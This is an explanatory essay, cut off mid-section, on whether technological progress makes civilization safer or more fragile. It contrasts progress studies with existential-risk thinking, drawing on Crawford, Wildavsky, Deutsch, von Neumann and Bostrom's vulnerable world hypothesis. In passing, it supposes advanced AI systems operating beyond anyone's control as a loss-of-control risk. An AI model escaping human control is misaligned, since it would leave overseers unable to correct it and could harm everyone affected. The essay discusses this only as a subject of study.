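# Does technological progress make civilization safer or more fragile? The dispute and its bearing on advanced AI

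## Two accounts of technology and disaster

Economists, philosophers, technologists and students of catastrophe disagree about whether technological progress makes civilization safer or more fragile. The robustness view is that growing wealth, knowledge and technology make civilization, on the whole, better able to prevent disasters, withstand them and recover. The fragility view is that the same growth in human power creates new ways for a single invention, actor or failure to devastate civilization. Much of the recent argument concerns advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose AI as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and advanced AI here means such systems that do most of those tasks as well as skilled people or better. The report uses "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear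 path to regaining it. One route to loss of control is a failure of alignment, which is the work of getting advanced AI to pursue what its makers and users intend.

### Nuclear fission, read twice

Both sides can cite nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms to release energy. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which both reactors and bombs depend on.

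In the 1950s people expected nuclear power to be the energy of the future, but it now supplies only about a tenth of the world's electricity, which disappoints writers on progress. One of them, Jason Crawford (2021), who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, reviewed a book on the subject by Jack Devanney, whose company designs reactors. Construction costs fell through the 1950s and 1960s, then began to rise around 1970. Devanney puts much of the blame on a rule that exposure to radiation must be "as low as reasonably achievable". Regulators treat the cost of a precaution as reasonable so long as nuclear power stays in the same price range as its competitors, so any saving the engineers find makes room for another requirement, and nuclear power can never become cheaper than the alternatives. The Sequoyah plant in the United States, due in 1973 for $300 million, opened in 1981 at a cost of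 $1.7 billion. Devanney counts three major accidents in under 15,000 reactor-years of operation and argues that the industry should admit that more will come, as airlines do with crashes. Crawford found the case compelling but added that he did not yet know enough to evaluate it fully. If Devanney is right, excessive fear of nuclear power has deprived the world of a great deal of clean energy, and most of the people affected never knew it.

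The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), tells the Szilard story for a different purpose. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that physics made the bomb so hard to build, since an easier recipe would have put it within reach of far more people. Even a bomb this hard to build remains a danger. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with between 2,100 and 2,200 of them on high alert on ballistic missiles. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired the following month.

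These two readings barely overlap. Crawford remarked that Devanney's book leaves out weapons proliferation, and Bostrom mentions reactors only in passing when he describes Szilard's idea. A reader could accept every fact in both and still not know whether fission had made the world safer, because the answer depends on how to weigh the lost benefits of unbuilt power stations against the risk of nuclear war.

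### Progress studies and the study of existential risk

Each reading has a community behind it. Progress studies got its name in July 2019, when Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Cowen's blog post *We need a new science of progress* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) quotes their definition of progress as the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organizational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that no broad movement was trying to understand how progress happens, or to speed it up. They said the relevant scholarship was fragmented. Someone who wants to know how to find and train talented students, for example, has to consult psychometricians, sociologists, anthropologists and economists, who do not necessarily go to the same conferences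 or read the same journals. Some readers on Twitter accused the pair of ignoring their predecessors, and Cowen replied that at least nine paragraphs of the fairly short essay discussed them.

Collison describes the essay as in some ways a sequel to an article he had written with Michael Nielsen, a physicist who later became one of the more careful writers on the fragility side. He lists several things that came after the essay, including the magazine *Works in Progress*, a newsletter by the economist Matt Clancy and a talk by Crawford. The 2019 definition of progress does not list safety separately, and the later argument that safety should count as part of progress came largely from Crawford.

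The study of existential risk is older than progress studies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual reason for singling out such risks is that, on many moral views, extinction would be far worse than the deaths it involved, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg give this reason in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), and it goes back at least to the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984. Bostrom's paper came out in November 2019, four months after the *Atlantic* essay. It introduced the vulnerable world hypothesis, that at some level of technology civilization is almost certain to be devastated unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Bostrom also called the cumulative effect of technology so far "overwhelmingly positive",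 so he and the founders of progress studies largely agreed about the last two hundred years.

### Steering and speed

The two communities compared their views in the early summer of 2021 on a web forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument where effort does the most good. Much of the interest in existential risk comes from the movement's longtermist wing, which gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Max Daniel (2021) gave what he admitted was a somewhat cartoonish summary of the differences. He thought that both camps regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous and underrated gain for human well-being, but that longtermists, asked for the other great turning points of history, would add the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb, when humanity first acquired the means to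 destroy itself.

Their fears about the future differ accordingly. On Daniel's account, the progress camp worries most about stagnation, because science seems to be slowing, ideas are getting harder to find, and economic growth may soon be over. Longtermists worry more about mismanaged progress, above all misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, and want to speed up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. They find the progress camp too indiscriminate in its optimism. The progress camp suspects that the risks longtermists describe are either unreal or can be reduced only by encouraging innovation in general. Crawford, replying in the comments, called this a good characterization.

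He then posted his own attempt to locate the disagreement, *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), where XR stands for existential risk. He asked readers to picture all of humanity in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good and that, barring a crash, faster would be better. The existential-risk side thinks the car is out of control and wants better steering before anyone accelerates, and perhaps wants the car to slow down. The progress side thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to regain speed, with better steering as a secondary concern. He also asked the existential-risk side whether any sacrifice would be too great for a small cut in existential risk, and whether they regard new technology as good by default or as bad until proven otherwise.

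One reply used the image of a journey differently. If the journey is a holiday, haste matters because time is limited, and the traveller need not reach any particular place. If humanity is emigrating from an unpleasant homeland to a permanent home, arriving matters much more than arriving early. Daniel made a similar argument with numbers. Over 500 years, annual growth of 3 per cent gives about 21 doublings of the economy, and growth of 2 per cent gives about 14, a difference of roughly a hundredfold. That is an enormous gain for a civilization with only five centuries left. But physical limits must end growth at such rates within thousands of years, if not hundreds, so for a civilization that might last billions of years, the extra speed matters very little compared with a small change in the odds of surviving. Crawford answered that he did not trust his own ability to extrapolate so far,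 and that he cared more about people now alive than about people who might one day exist.

So part of the dispute is about values and time horizons, and no evidence about technology will settle that part. The car image also treats speed and steering as separate controls. But Crawford himself had suggested, in his comments on Daniel's list, that more knowledge, technology and wealth may be the best way to reduce the dangers ahead, in which case progress would itself help with the steering.

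### Terms for failure and survival

Both sides use several of the same terms, though writers do not always mean the same thing by them. A town that gets its food over a river bridge can illustrate most of them. Robustness is the capacity to keep working through a shock, as when the bridge stands through the worst flood on record. Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it, as when the bridge falls but the town has a month's food in store and a ferry running within the week. Fragility is the tendency of a modest shock to do outsized damage, as when the shops hold two days' food and a single cancelled delivery empties them. A single point of failure is a component, actor or system whose failure alone brings down everything that depends on it. The bridge is one if no other road leads into town. Tail risk is the part of expected harm that comes from rare, extreme events.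 If one flood in a century does more damage than all the others together, most of the town's flood risk is tail risk.

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers the permanent blighting of humanity's potential as well as extinction. A virus that left no survivors would qualify, and so might a worldwide tyranny that never ended. He sets a lower bar for what he calls the devastation of civilization, which requires either the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

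"Resilience" is used in two senses, which causes some confusion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start, response keeps it from becoming a severe global one, and resilience makes a severe global catastrophe less likely to kill everyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word in its more common and much broader sense, for any measure that helps a society absorb and recover from shocks, such as strengthening critical infrastructure.

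### Hazards of nature and hazards that people make

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also sort risks by origin. Natural risks, such as a large asteroid or a deadly pandemic that evolves naturally, arise outside human control. They sort the rest by how many people it takes to cause the harm and by what those people know and intend. A few people might cause harm that nobody foresaw, perhaps with a new technology. They might cause an accident that someone had foreseen, such as a nuclear war that begins with a faulty system, or they might intend the harm, like terrorists who release an engineered virus. Large numbers of people can do damage unknowingly, as with asbestos, or knowingly because they fail to coordinate, as with greenhouse gases. They can also go to war.

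The boundary between natural and human-made risks is not perfectly clean, since people can learn to deflect asteroids, and a natural catastrophe that foresight could have stopped is partly a human failure. But the distinction matters a great deal, because the usual evidence for the robustness view concerns storms, famines and infections, while the fragility view rests mainly on weapons and inventions. One reply to Crawford argued that faster technology probably lowers natural risks in the long run but pushes human-made risks in no consistent direction. If the natural risk of extinction was tiny to begin with, lowering it further does not count for much.

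### Two senses of "safer"

A world can be safer because fewer people die in an ordinary year, or because total catastrophe has become less likely. The two can come apart, and some invented numbers show how far. Suppose that better medicine, building codes and warning systems cut deaths from disasters from 500,000 a year to 50,000. Suppose also that a new weapon brings with it, every year, one chance in a thousand of a war that kills a billion people. Expected deaths per year are then

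50,000 + (0.001 × 1,000,000,000) = 1,050,000,

which is more than double the old figure. Yet the chance of getting through 75 years without the war is 0.999 to the power of 75, or about 93 per cent. Most people who lived out their lives in that world would see only the improvement.

Conversely, the world would become safer in the second sense and more dangerous in the first if governments dismantled their nuclear arsenals while road deaths climbed. A quick way to make vaccines against new viruses would make the world safer in both senses, and an arms race that drained money from hospitals would make it more dangerous in both.

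Fission is probably a mixed case. Replacing a coal plant with a reactor prevents illness caused by burning coal, which makes ordinary years safer, but nuclear warheads on alert add a chance of catastrophe that did not exist in 1933. Much of the dispute comes from confusing safety in ordinary years with the risk of catastrophe. Writers on progress do this when they answer Bostrom with falling death rates from storms and disease, and students of existential risk do it when they treat the hydrogen bomb as proof that those gains were illusory.

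The second sense is also harder to measure. Governments count deaths every year, but there are no human extinctions to count, so estimates of that risk depend on models, trends and expert judgement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite one set of estimates ranging from 0.00003 per cent to 5 per cent for different scenarios that could eventually end in irreversible collapse.

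## The case that progress makes civilization safer

Falling death rates from disasters are the best-known evidence for the robustness view, but a trend without an explanation might end at any time. The view's more careful defenders therefore try to explain why technology should make people safer. Crawford gave his explanation in his essay *Towards a philosophy of safety*. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the physicist David Deutsch had already made a large part of the general argument.

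Crawford counts safety as one dimension of progress, along with speed, cost and power. "A safer technology is a better technology", he writes in his newsletter, The Roots of Progress. Drug trials delay new medicines, but on this view they are part of pharmaceutical progress, because better testing is one of the ways medicine has improved. This is partly a choice of definition, which does not show that progress makes people safer. His more important claims are that general capabilities protect people against whole classes of danger, that people make each technology safer after they introduce it, and that over time they do more of this work before release.

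### Protection that needs no forecast

Some protections, such as lightning rods, work against only one danger, while others work against many, including some that nobody has thought of. Crawford's examples of the broader kind are industrial energy and strong materials, which protect people from storms, and plentiful harvests, which protect them from famine. Broad-spectrum antivirals, drugs that would work against many viruses, would help in a new pandemic even if nobody had predicted which virus would cause it. Wealth and infrastructure help a society cope with almost any emergency.

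*Blind optimism is not a cure for blind pessimism*, a section of Crawford's book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, describes how new technology averted a predicted food shortage. In a speech in Bristol in 1898, the chemist William Crookes warned that Europe was running out of wheat. He argued that farmland was finite and that, at the average yield of the time, 12.7 bushels an acre, population growth would outpace the supply after 1931. Fertilizer could raise yields, but the only large source of nitrate was in Chile and would not last, so he called on chemists to make fertilizer from the nitrogen in the air. By 1913 Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch had an industrial process for doing so, and without it billions of people now alive would starve.

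The record wheat crop of 1931 came mainly from planting more land, not from fertilizer. Crookes had thought such an expansion unlikely, but drought-resistant varieties and tractors had made poor fields worth working. The internal combustion engine was a general capability that helped with the food supply, a problem its inventors were not working on, as Crawford's theory would lead one to expect.

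General capabilities can be used for many kinds of harm as well as good. Synthetic ammonia also kept Germany supplied with explosives during the First World War, a use that Crawford's account leaves out.

### Solutionism and the electrical fire

Crawford calls Crookes's attitude solutionism, by which he means admitting the problems that technology creates and setting out to solve them. He contrasts it with the passivity of blind optimists, who deny that there is a problem, and of blind pessimists, who deny that there is a solution. His example of a blind pessimist is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* (written with his wife Anne) declared the battle to feed humanity lost. By that year the plant breeder Norman Borlaug could report that Mexican wheat yields had risen from 760 pounds an acre to almost 2,500.

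Solutionism includes solutions that are not machines. Crawford's *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, the second part of the chapter, attributes safer roads to driving tests, licences and campaigns against drunk driving as well as to seat belts and air bags. But most of the chapter is about the technical side, which he thinks historians have neglected, and his first case is electricity.

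Electric light at first increased fires, although people had expected it to reduce them by replacing candles and oil lamps. Insurers were losing heavily on buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had learned that the cause was faulty products and installations, such as exposed wiring and unsafe heating elements. One insurance executive remembered that petroleum had caused some of the greatest fires when it was new, until people understood it well enough to write rules for its use. He proposed writing rules for electricity too, starting with what they already knew and improving the rules as they learned more from experience and research.

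The fire insurers sponsored Underwriters Laboratories to do this. Its engineers measured the copper and rubber in electrical wire, bent and stretched the wire, and put it under water to see whether current leaked. They also tested for misuse, including small objects that "mischievous boys" might push into a machine. One manufacturer planned to sell a toaster for ten cents. The engineers stood it on a pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and within six minutes flames had enveloped it.

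A manufacturer could submit a good sample and then sell a bad product, so the laboratory also bought goods on the open market and inspected hundreds of factories. Buyers came to trust its label enough to pay significantly more for products that carried it, which gave manufacturers a reason to pay for testing. By 1923 the laboratory had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year.

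Today arson causes more fires in the United States than electronics or appliances do. But Crawford gives no count of electrical fires before and after the laboratory opened, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from testing rather than from better wiring, building codes and fire brigades.

The conditions were also very favourable for learning. Fires were frequent and separate, so a faulty toaster might burn down a house, or at worst a district, without affecting the rest of the country. The companies that paid for the damage could afford it and badly wanted fewer fires. Engineers could also reproduce the failure on a bench.

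Smog was harder to reduce because no insurer paid for the damage. In 1954 the engineer Eugene Houdry was demonstrating catalytic devices that cleaned exhaust, but American car makers began searching intensively for solutions only when clean air laws forced them to in the 1960s. By the early 1980s, after the catalytic converter had become standard equipment, hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions had fallen 96 per cent from 1960s levels. Crawford agrees that the law mattered here, but he objects to histories in which technology creates problems and only activists and governments solve them.

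### From reaction to testing in advance

In both cases the harm came first. Crawford thinks this order has been changing, and drugs are his clearest example. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed more than 100 Americans before inspectors could track down the remaining supplies. A 1938 law required companies to test drugs for safety before selling them but did not specify how. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spent about two decades working out how many animals to use, which species to test, and how long to observe them. The guidelines they published in 1959 called for at least three species, including a non-rodent, because species react differently to the same dose.

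Researchers in genetic engineering acted earlier, while techniques for recombining DNA were still confined to laboratories. Some of them saw that the techniques might create dangerous pathogens and called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, they agreed on levels of risk and safety procedures for each. Crawford sees the same shift in self-driving cars, which developers have tested far more thoroughly than anyone tested the first cars, and in the tests that AI companies run on new models before release.

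The FDA's scientists could write the 1959 guidelines because they had years of trials behind them, including some that had failed because researchers used too few animals. People learned how to test in advance partly by making mistakes, so this kind of foresight is likely to be best where they already have a lot of experience with similar things.

### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky made experience central to his theory long before progress studies had a name. In 1979 he published an article titled "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and then a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gases. A few days later, in a letter to the journal *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he wrote that the accident had not refuted him. His critics wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that allowed no trials without guarantees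 against error, and he thought nobody could follow it.

Wildavsky argued, roughly, that people can predict harm only from experience or from theory. If gaining experience is too dangerous, they have only theory, and they can always use it to think of more things that might go wrong. Ruling these out one by one is extremely expensive. Small firms cannot afford it, so fewer people try anything new, and the money spent on it is no longer available for dealing with whatever does go wrong. Wildavsky thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. In a comment on Crawford's draft, Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has built on Wildavsky's work, added another of Wildavsky's points, that existing hazards go on causing harm when people do not try things that might reduce them.

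Wildavsky developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* distinguishes two strategies. With anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. With resilience, people cope with dangers after they appear and learn to bounce back. His example of a resilient arrangement is a drug industry that can create new drugs for new diseases. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" in a narrower sense.

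Wildavsky argued that anticipation is the better strategy only under demanding conditions. People must know what is going to happen, when, how to stop it and how much to do, and they must then do it. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a largely critical review, the sociologist James Short (1990) summarizes this position as a preference for resilience except where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it.

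Resilience has requirements too, but they are more general. An article on the economics website Econlib, published under his name and Adam Wildavsky's, lists organizational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. A society can build these without knowing what it will need them for, and it gets most of them from economic growth. This is how Wildavsky arrived at his best-known slogan, *Richer is Safer*, which was the title of a 1980 essay.

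The evidence that richer is safer is strong for whole countries over long periods. Tuberculosis killed about 185 of every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of the twentieth century and 0.3 at the start of the twenty-first. Wildavsky's 1981 version of *Richer is Safer* used British figures in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. According to the lawyer Peter Huber, quoted in the Econlib article, a 15 per cent pay rise would reduce risk for a 45-year-old man working in manufacturing about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

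If this is right, an expensive safety rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. Wildavsky concluded, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, that every such rule should at least save more people than it kills. Walter Olson, reviewing the book in Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, thought that a rule costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves probably does more harm than good, although nobody could ever say who had died because of it.

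This step is weaker than the one before. Martin Katzman, in a friendly 1988 review of *Searching for Safety*, accepted that richer was safer on average but doubted that a little more wealth always bought a little more safety. Infant mortality was higher in the United States than in most industrialized countries, and people in relatively poor Utah lived longer than people in richer Nevada. Comparisons between individuals have a further problem, because illness causes poverty as well as resulting from it. Huber's figure therefore probably overstates how much a pay rise would help. Wildavsky's argument works best for poor countries and for very costly rules that prevent very little harm.

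### Deutsch on problems and knowledge

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues more abstractly, from the laws of physics. He holds that any physical change is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Problems are inevitable because people always know less than they might, but no particular problem is inevitable. He also holds that problems are soluble, by which he means "that the right knowledge would solve them" (quoted in Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*).

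Deutsch concludes from this that people can take precautions only against dangers they foresee, and that even those precautions will eventually fail. To prepare for the dangers they don't foresee, he writes in a line quoted on Goodreads, "we need rapid progress in science and technology and as much wealth as possible". This is close to Wildavsky's conclusion, but Deutsch argues from physics and the theory of knowledge, while Wildavsky relied on mortality tables.

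Deutsch also attacks forecasts that leave out what people have yet to learn. He tells of a condemned prisoner who wins time by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In an extract printed in New York Moves, Deutsch writes that the prisoner may find a way out that he cannot now imagine, and so should not plan as though no new idea will ever come. The story is a fair reply to Ehrlich. But harmful inventions are no easier to foresee than helpful ones, so the argument gives no reason to expect unknown ideas to be mostly good.

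Asteroids are the best example for Deutsch's side, because they threaten a civilization whether or not it develops technology, but only one with telescopes and rockets could do anything about them. He has long argued against the picture of the earth as a spaceship. In a 2005 talk, he describes this as the idea that the earth is a uniquely suitable home in a hostile universe. On that picture, safety means not damaging the ship, but an asteroid could hit it however careful the passengers were.

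Large meteorite impacts are a serious risk even though none has happened in recorded history. A table in the Econlib article puts their average annual death rate at 0.04 per 100,000 people, between lightning at 0.02 and floods at 0.05. In a world of eight billion people, that would average 3,200 deaths a year. Almost all of them would occur in a single very rare event, so this is a nearly pure case of tail risk. The estimate is rough and rather old.

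Astronomers have improved the odds since then, in the sense that their surveys have ruled out one danger and would give warning of others. The physicist Mark Boslough (2016) noted that after two decades of surveys they would already have found any asteroid ten kilometres wide, the size that could cause mass extinction, if one were on course to hit the earth. Some smaller ones that could still kill billions remained undiscovered. Removing such a danger requires pushing the asteroid off its path. NASA showed that this was possible in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one.

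Deutsch has said that, where asteroids are concerned, "we live in an era of unprecedented safety", according to APS's *The Healthiest Typeface*. He still favours settling space because an asteroid might one day come that even nuclear weapons could not stop, according to a review by Peter Forbes quoted in The Marginalian (2011).

The example shows that a world without advanced technology would not be safe, but it is much weaker evidence about the balance of risks, because large impacts are so rare.

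### The argument in six steps

Crawford, Wildavsky and Deutsch do not agree on everything, but a single argument can combine what they say:

1. Civilization faces serious dangers whether or not anyone invents anything, so standing still is not safe.
2. Nobody can foresee all of these dangers, so precautions against the known ones are not enough.
3. Knowledge, wealth and general technical ability help against many kinds of danger, including unforeseen ones.
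4. People gain these things largely by trying what is new, and some of what they try goes wrong.
5. When something goes wrong, people notice, find the cause and reduce the hazard, and with experience they do more of this in advance.
6. Taken together, new technologies therefore remove more danger than they add.

Almost everyone who thinks progress makes civilization more fragile can accept that nature is dangerous, that foresight is limited and that wealth helps. They dispute whether people can always correct their errors, and whether progress makes civilization safer on balance. Wildavsky argued that since society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive, the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objected that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, and that some of the gains in health came from governments monitoring disease,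 which is anticipation more than resilience. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests usually favour the kind of trial and error that improves safety, and thought Wildavsky had too little to say to people harmed by other people's experiments.

Even if Wildavsky's argument holds for everything invented so far, it describes only the average effect of past technologies, so it does not rule out a new one whose dangers outweigh all the earlier gains.

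### Learning by error needs survivors

The main weakness is in the fifth step. Underwriters Laboratories could learn from fires because insurers, engineers and most of the city survived them. Wildavsky's own theory depends on this kind of survival. His "rule of sacrifice" holds that the stability of the whole depends on letting the parts take risks, so that society can learn when some firms fail and some experiments go wrong. The rule makes no sense if the part taking the risk can destroy the whole. In his 1979 letter, he wanted many sources of energy so that no single failure would be crippling, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate.

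Crawford saw the difficulty when Thierer recommended Wildavsky to him. He replied that he largely agreed, but that people cannot risk an error when the result could be catastrophic, and that in the existential case "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes". He wrote that worse risks need more analysis and planning beforehand. This is a large concession, because it means that learning from mistakes, the method that made electricity safe, cannot be used for the most serious dangers.

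Crawford also writes in the draft that as technology develops, people gain power and can therefore do more damage. Nuclear weapons made total war much more dangerous, and engineered pandemics or AI systems beyond human control may soon be more dangerous still. So the same technological progress that protects people against storms and famines also makes the worst possible accident larger, and raises the chance that civilization will not survive its first error.

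*The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) described a situation in which the slightest error might spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, and said that people would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but maintained that resilience was usually better. He disputed how often such cases arise. In 1979 he was arguing mostly about reactors, food additives and factory chemicals, and he was probably right that activists exaggerated many of those dangers. That doesn't mean he would have been right about an engineered virus.

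Deutsch's definition of "soluble" leaves the same gap. A problem is soluble if physics allows people to solve it with the right knowledge, but they may not find that knowledge in time, so a soluble problem could still destroy a civilization. The astronomer Martin Rees debated Deutsch in 2015, and the summary of the event in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* describes Rees as an optimist about technology and a pessimist about politics. That combination is consistent with what Deutsch says about physics, since a government may have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it.

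One reply is that resilience still matters in a catastrophe and that excessive caution can weaken it. Another commenter on Crawford's draft thought the FDA was a bigger obstacle to pandemic protection than the legality of dangerous research, because without the FDA people could have had Covid vaccines by the spring of 2020. The date is the commenter's guess, but the general point is reasonable. Faster vaccines would help against a natural or engineered virus, unless it spread faster than anyone could make them.

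A harder problem for both sides is that anticipation works best where people have plenty of experience, and nobody has experience of a catastrophe that ends civilization. Crawford admits that beyond some limit prediction becomes "prophecy", a word he takes from Deutsch and the philosopher Karl Popper. He opposes a general slowdown and broad bans on research, but accepts narrow or temporary bans. His example of a narrow ban is one on certain experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, since the risks are large and the benefits minor. In the revised essay he also discusses differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He thinks biologists and AI researchers have begun to look further ahead than earlier inventors did, but adds that the change "may not be enough, or fast enough".

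## The case that some inventions could destroy civilization

Crawford's doubt about whether foresight can keep up with invention is at least seventy years old. In 1955 *Fortune* asked a group of prominent Americans to describe the next 25 years of progress. According to The Free Press, most expected a fabulous future. The exception was John von Neumann's *Can we survive technology?* (1955). Von Neumann, a mathematician, had pioneered game theory and the modern computer, and one of his machines had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb.

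Von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had stayed manageable because it had room to spread. Faster machines and communications mostly let people do bigger things over a larger area in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, since human reactions and habits set the pace of most activities. Countries could absorb the resulting strains as long as they could expand and merge into larger political units. But the earth has a fixed size, and he thought technology was now close to that limit.

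The problem appeared first in war. By 1940, Russia was the only country in continental Europe that could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

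Von Neumann called technologies "always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly", and this was why he saw no easy solution. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes a later passage where he wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". All he could recommend was a long sequence of small, correct decisions. At the end of the essay, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he declined to give a complete recipe for survival and asked for patience, flexibility and intelligence.

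Von Neumann had said it would be presumptuous to predict war between the superpowers, and none had come by 1980. His argument was very general. The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces the idea back to a speech on the atomic bomb that the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945. Neither man defined how dangerous an invention would have to be, or in what kind of world, but Bostrom did.

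### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and he counts nuclear weapons as grey. European ships and weapons came close to being a black ball for the peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.

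Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses "technology" broadly, to include ideologies, scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as well as machines.

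Bostrom has in mind devastation that kills 15 per cent of people or more than halves world output for over a decade, which would be far worse than anything in the twentieth century. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold well below extinction because he wants to know what could justify drastic changes in government. Someone who hates surveillance might still accept a lot of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

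The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

- **Weak preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Every state forbids murder, and murders still happen.
- **Weak global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
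- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue money, power, status or convenience, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He then distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate such a world, and illustrates each with a thought experiment.

### Easy nuclear weapons

Suppose that in 1933 Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a few common objects. He would want to keep it secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the idea. If the government banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would wonder what it was hiding, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery independently. The police could not confiscate the materials, because every house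 would contain them.

A great many people would soon know how to destroy a city. Some would do it out of hatred or revenge, to extort money, or just to see what would happen. In Bostrom's more optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, with informers and constant police raids. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

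Bostrom calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. It does not require many people to be wicked. If each of *n* people is able to carry out an attack, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a million and a thousand people are able to attack, the chance of a year without an attack is 99.9 per cent. If a million people are able to, the chance is about 37 per cent, and if ten million are, about one in 22,000.

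The amount of harm matters as well as the ease of causing it. Bostrom imagines two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the result is one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably escape destruction, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it is a disease that could kill billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

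Making people kinder would probably reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose the apocalyptic residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people, and nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a new weapon. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so the number is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual to 4,000 would then help only if it took between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers, so the overall risk would fall by about 8 per cent. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction of 5 or 10 per cent.

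### A safe first strike

In what Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability, only a few powerful actors can cause the harm, but they have strong reasons to do it. His example starts from the Cold War. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. Missile submarines were especially useful because an enemy could not expect to find them all. Neither side could gain much by attacking first, and many strategists think this kept the peace. Before then, American war plans had leaned much more towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis.

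Now suppose that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could have destroyed other warheads over a much wider area, and that nobody could have detected a missile launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, or at least expected to, and the other side would have been defenceless. A government that wanted only to survive would then have had a reason to strike first. It would also have known that its rival had the same reason, which would have made waiting even more dangerous.

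The scenario has some basis in fact. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who said that for a time in the Cold War the Americans knew exactly where each Soviet missile submarine was. He also cites researchers who argue that better sensors and data processing now threaten the deterrents of states with small arsenals.

### Worse global warming

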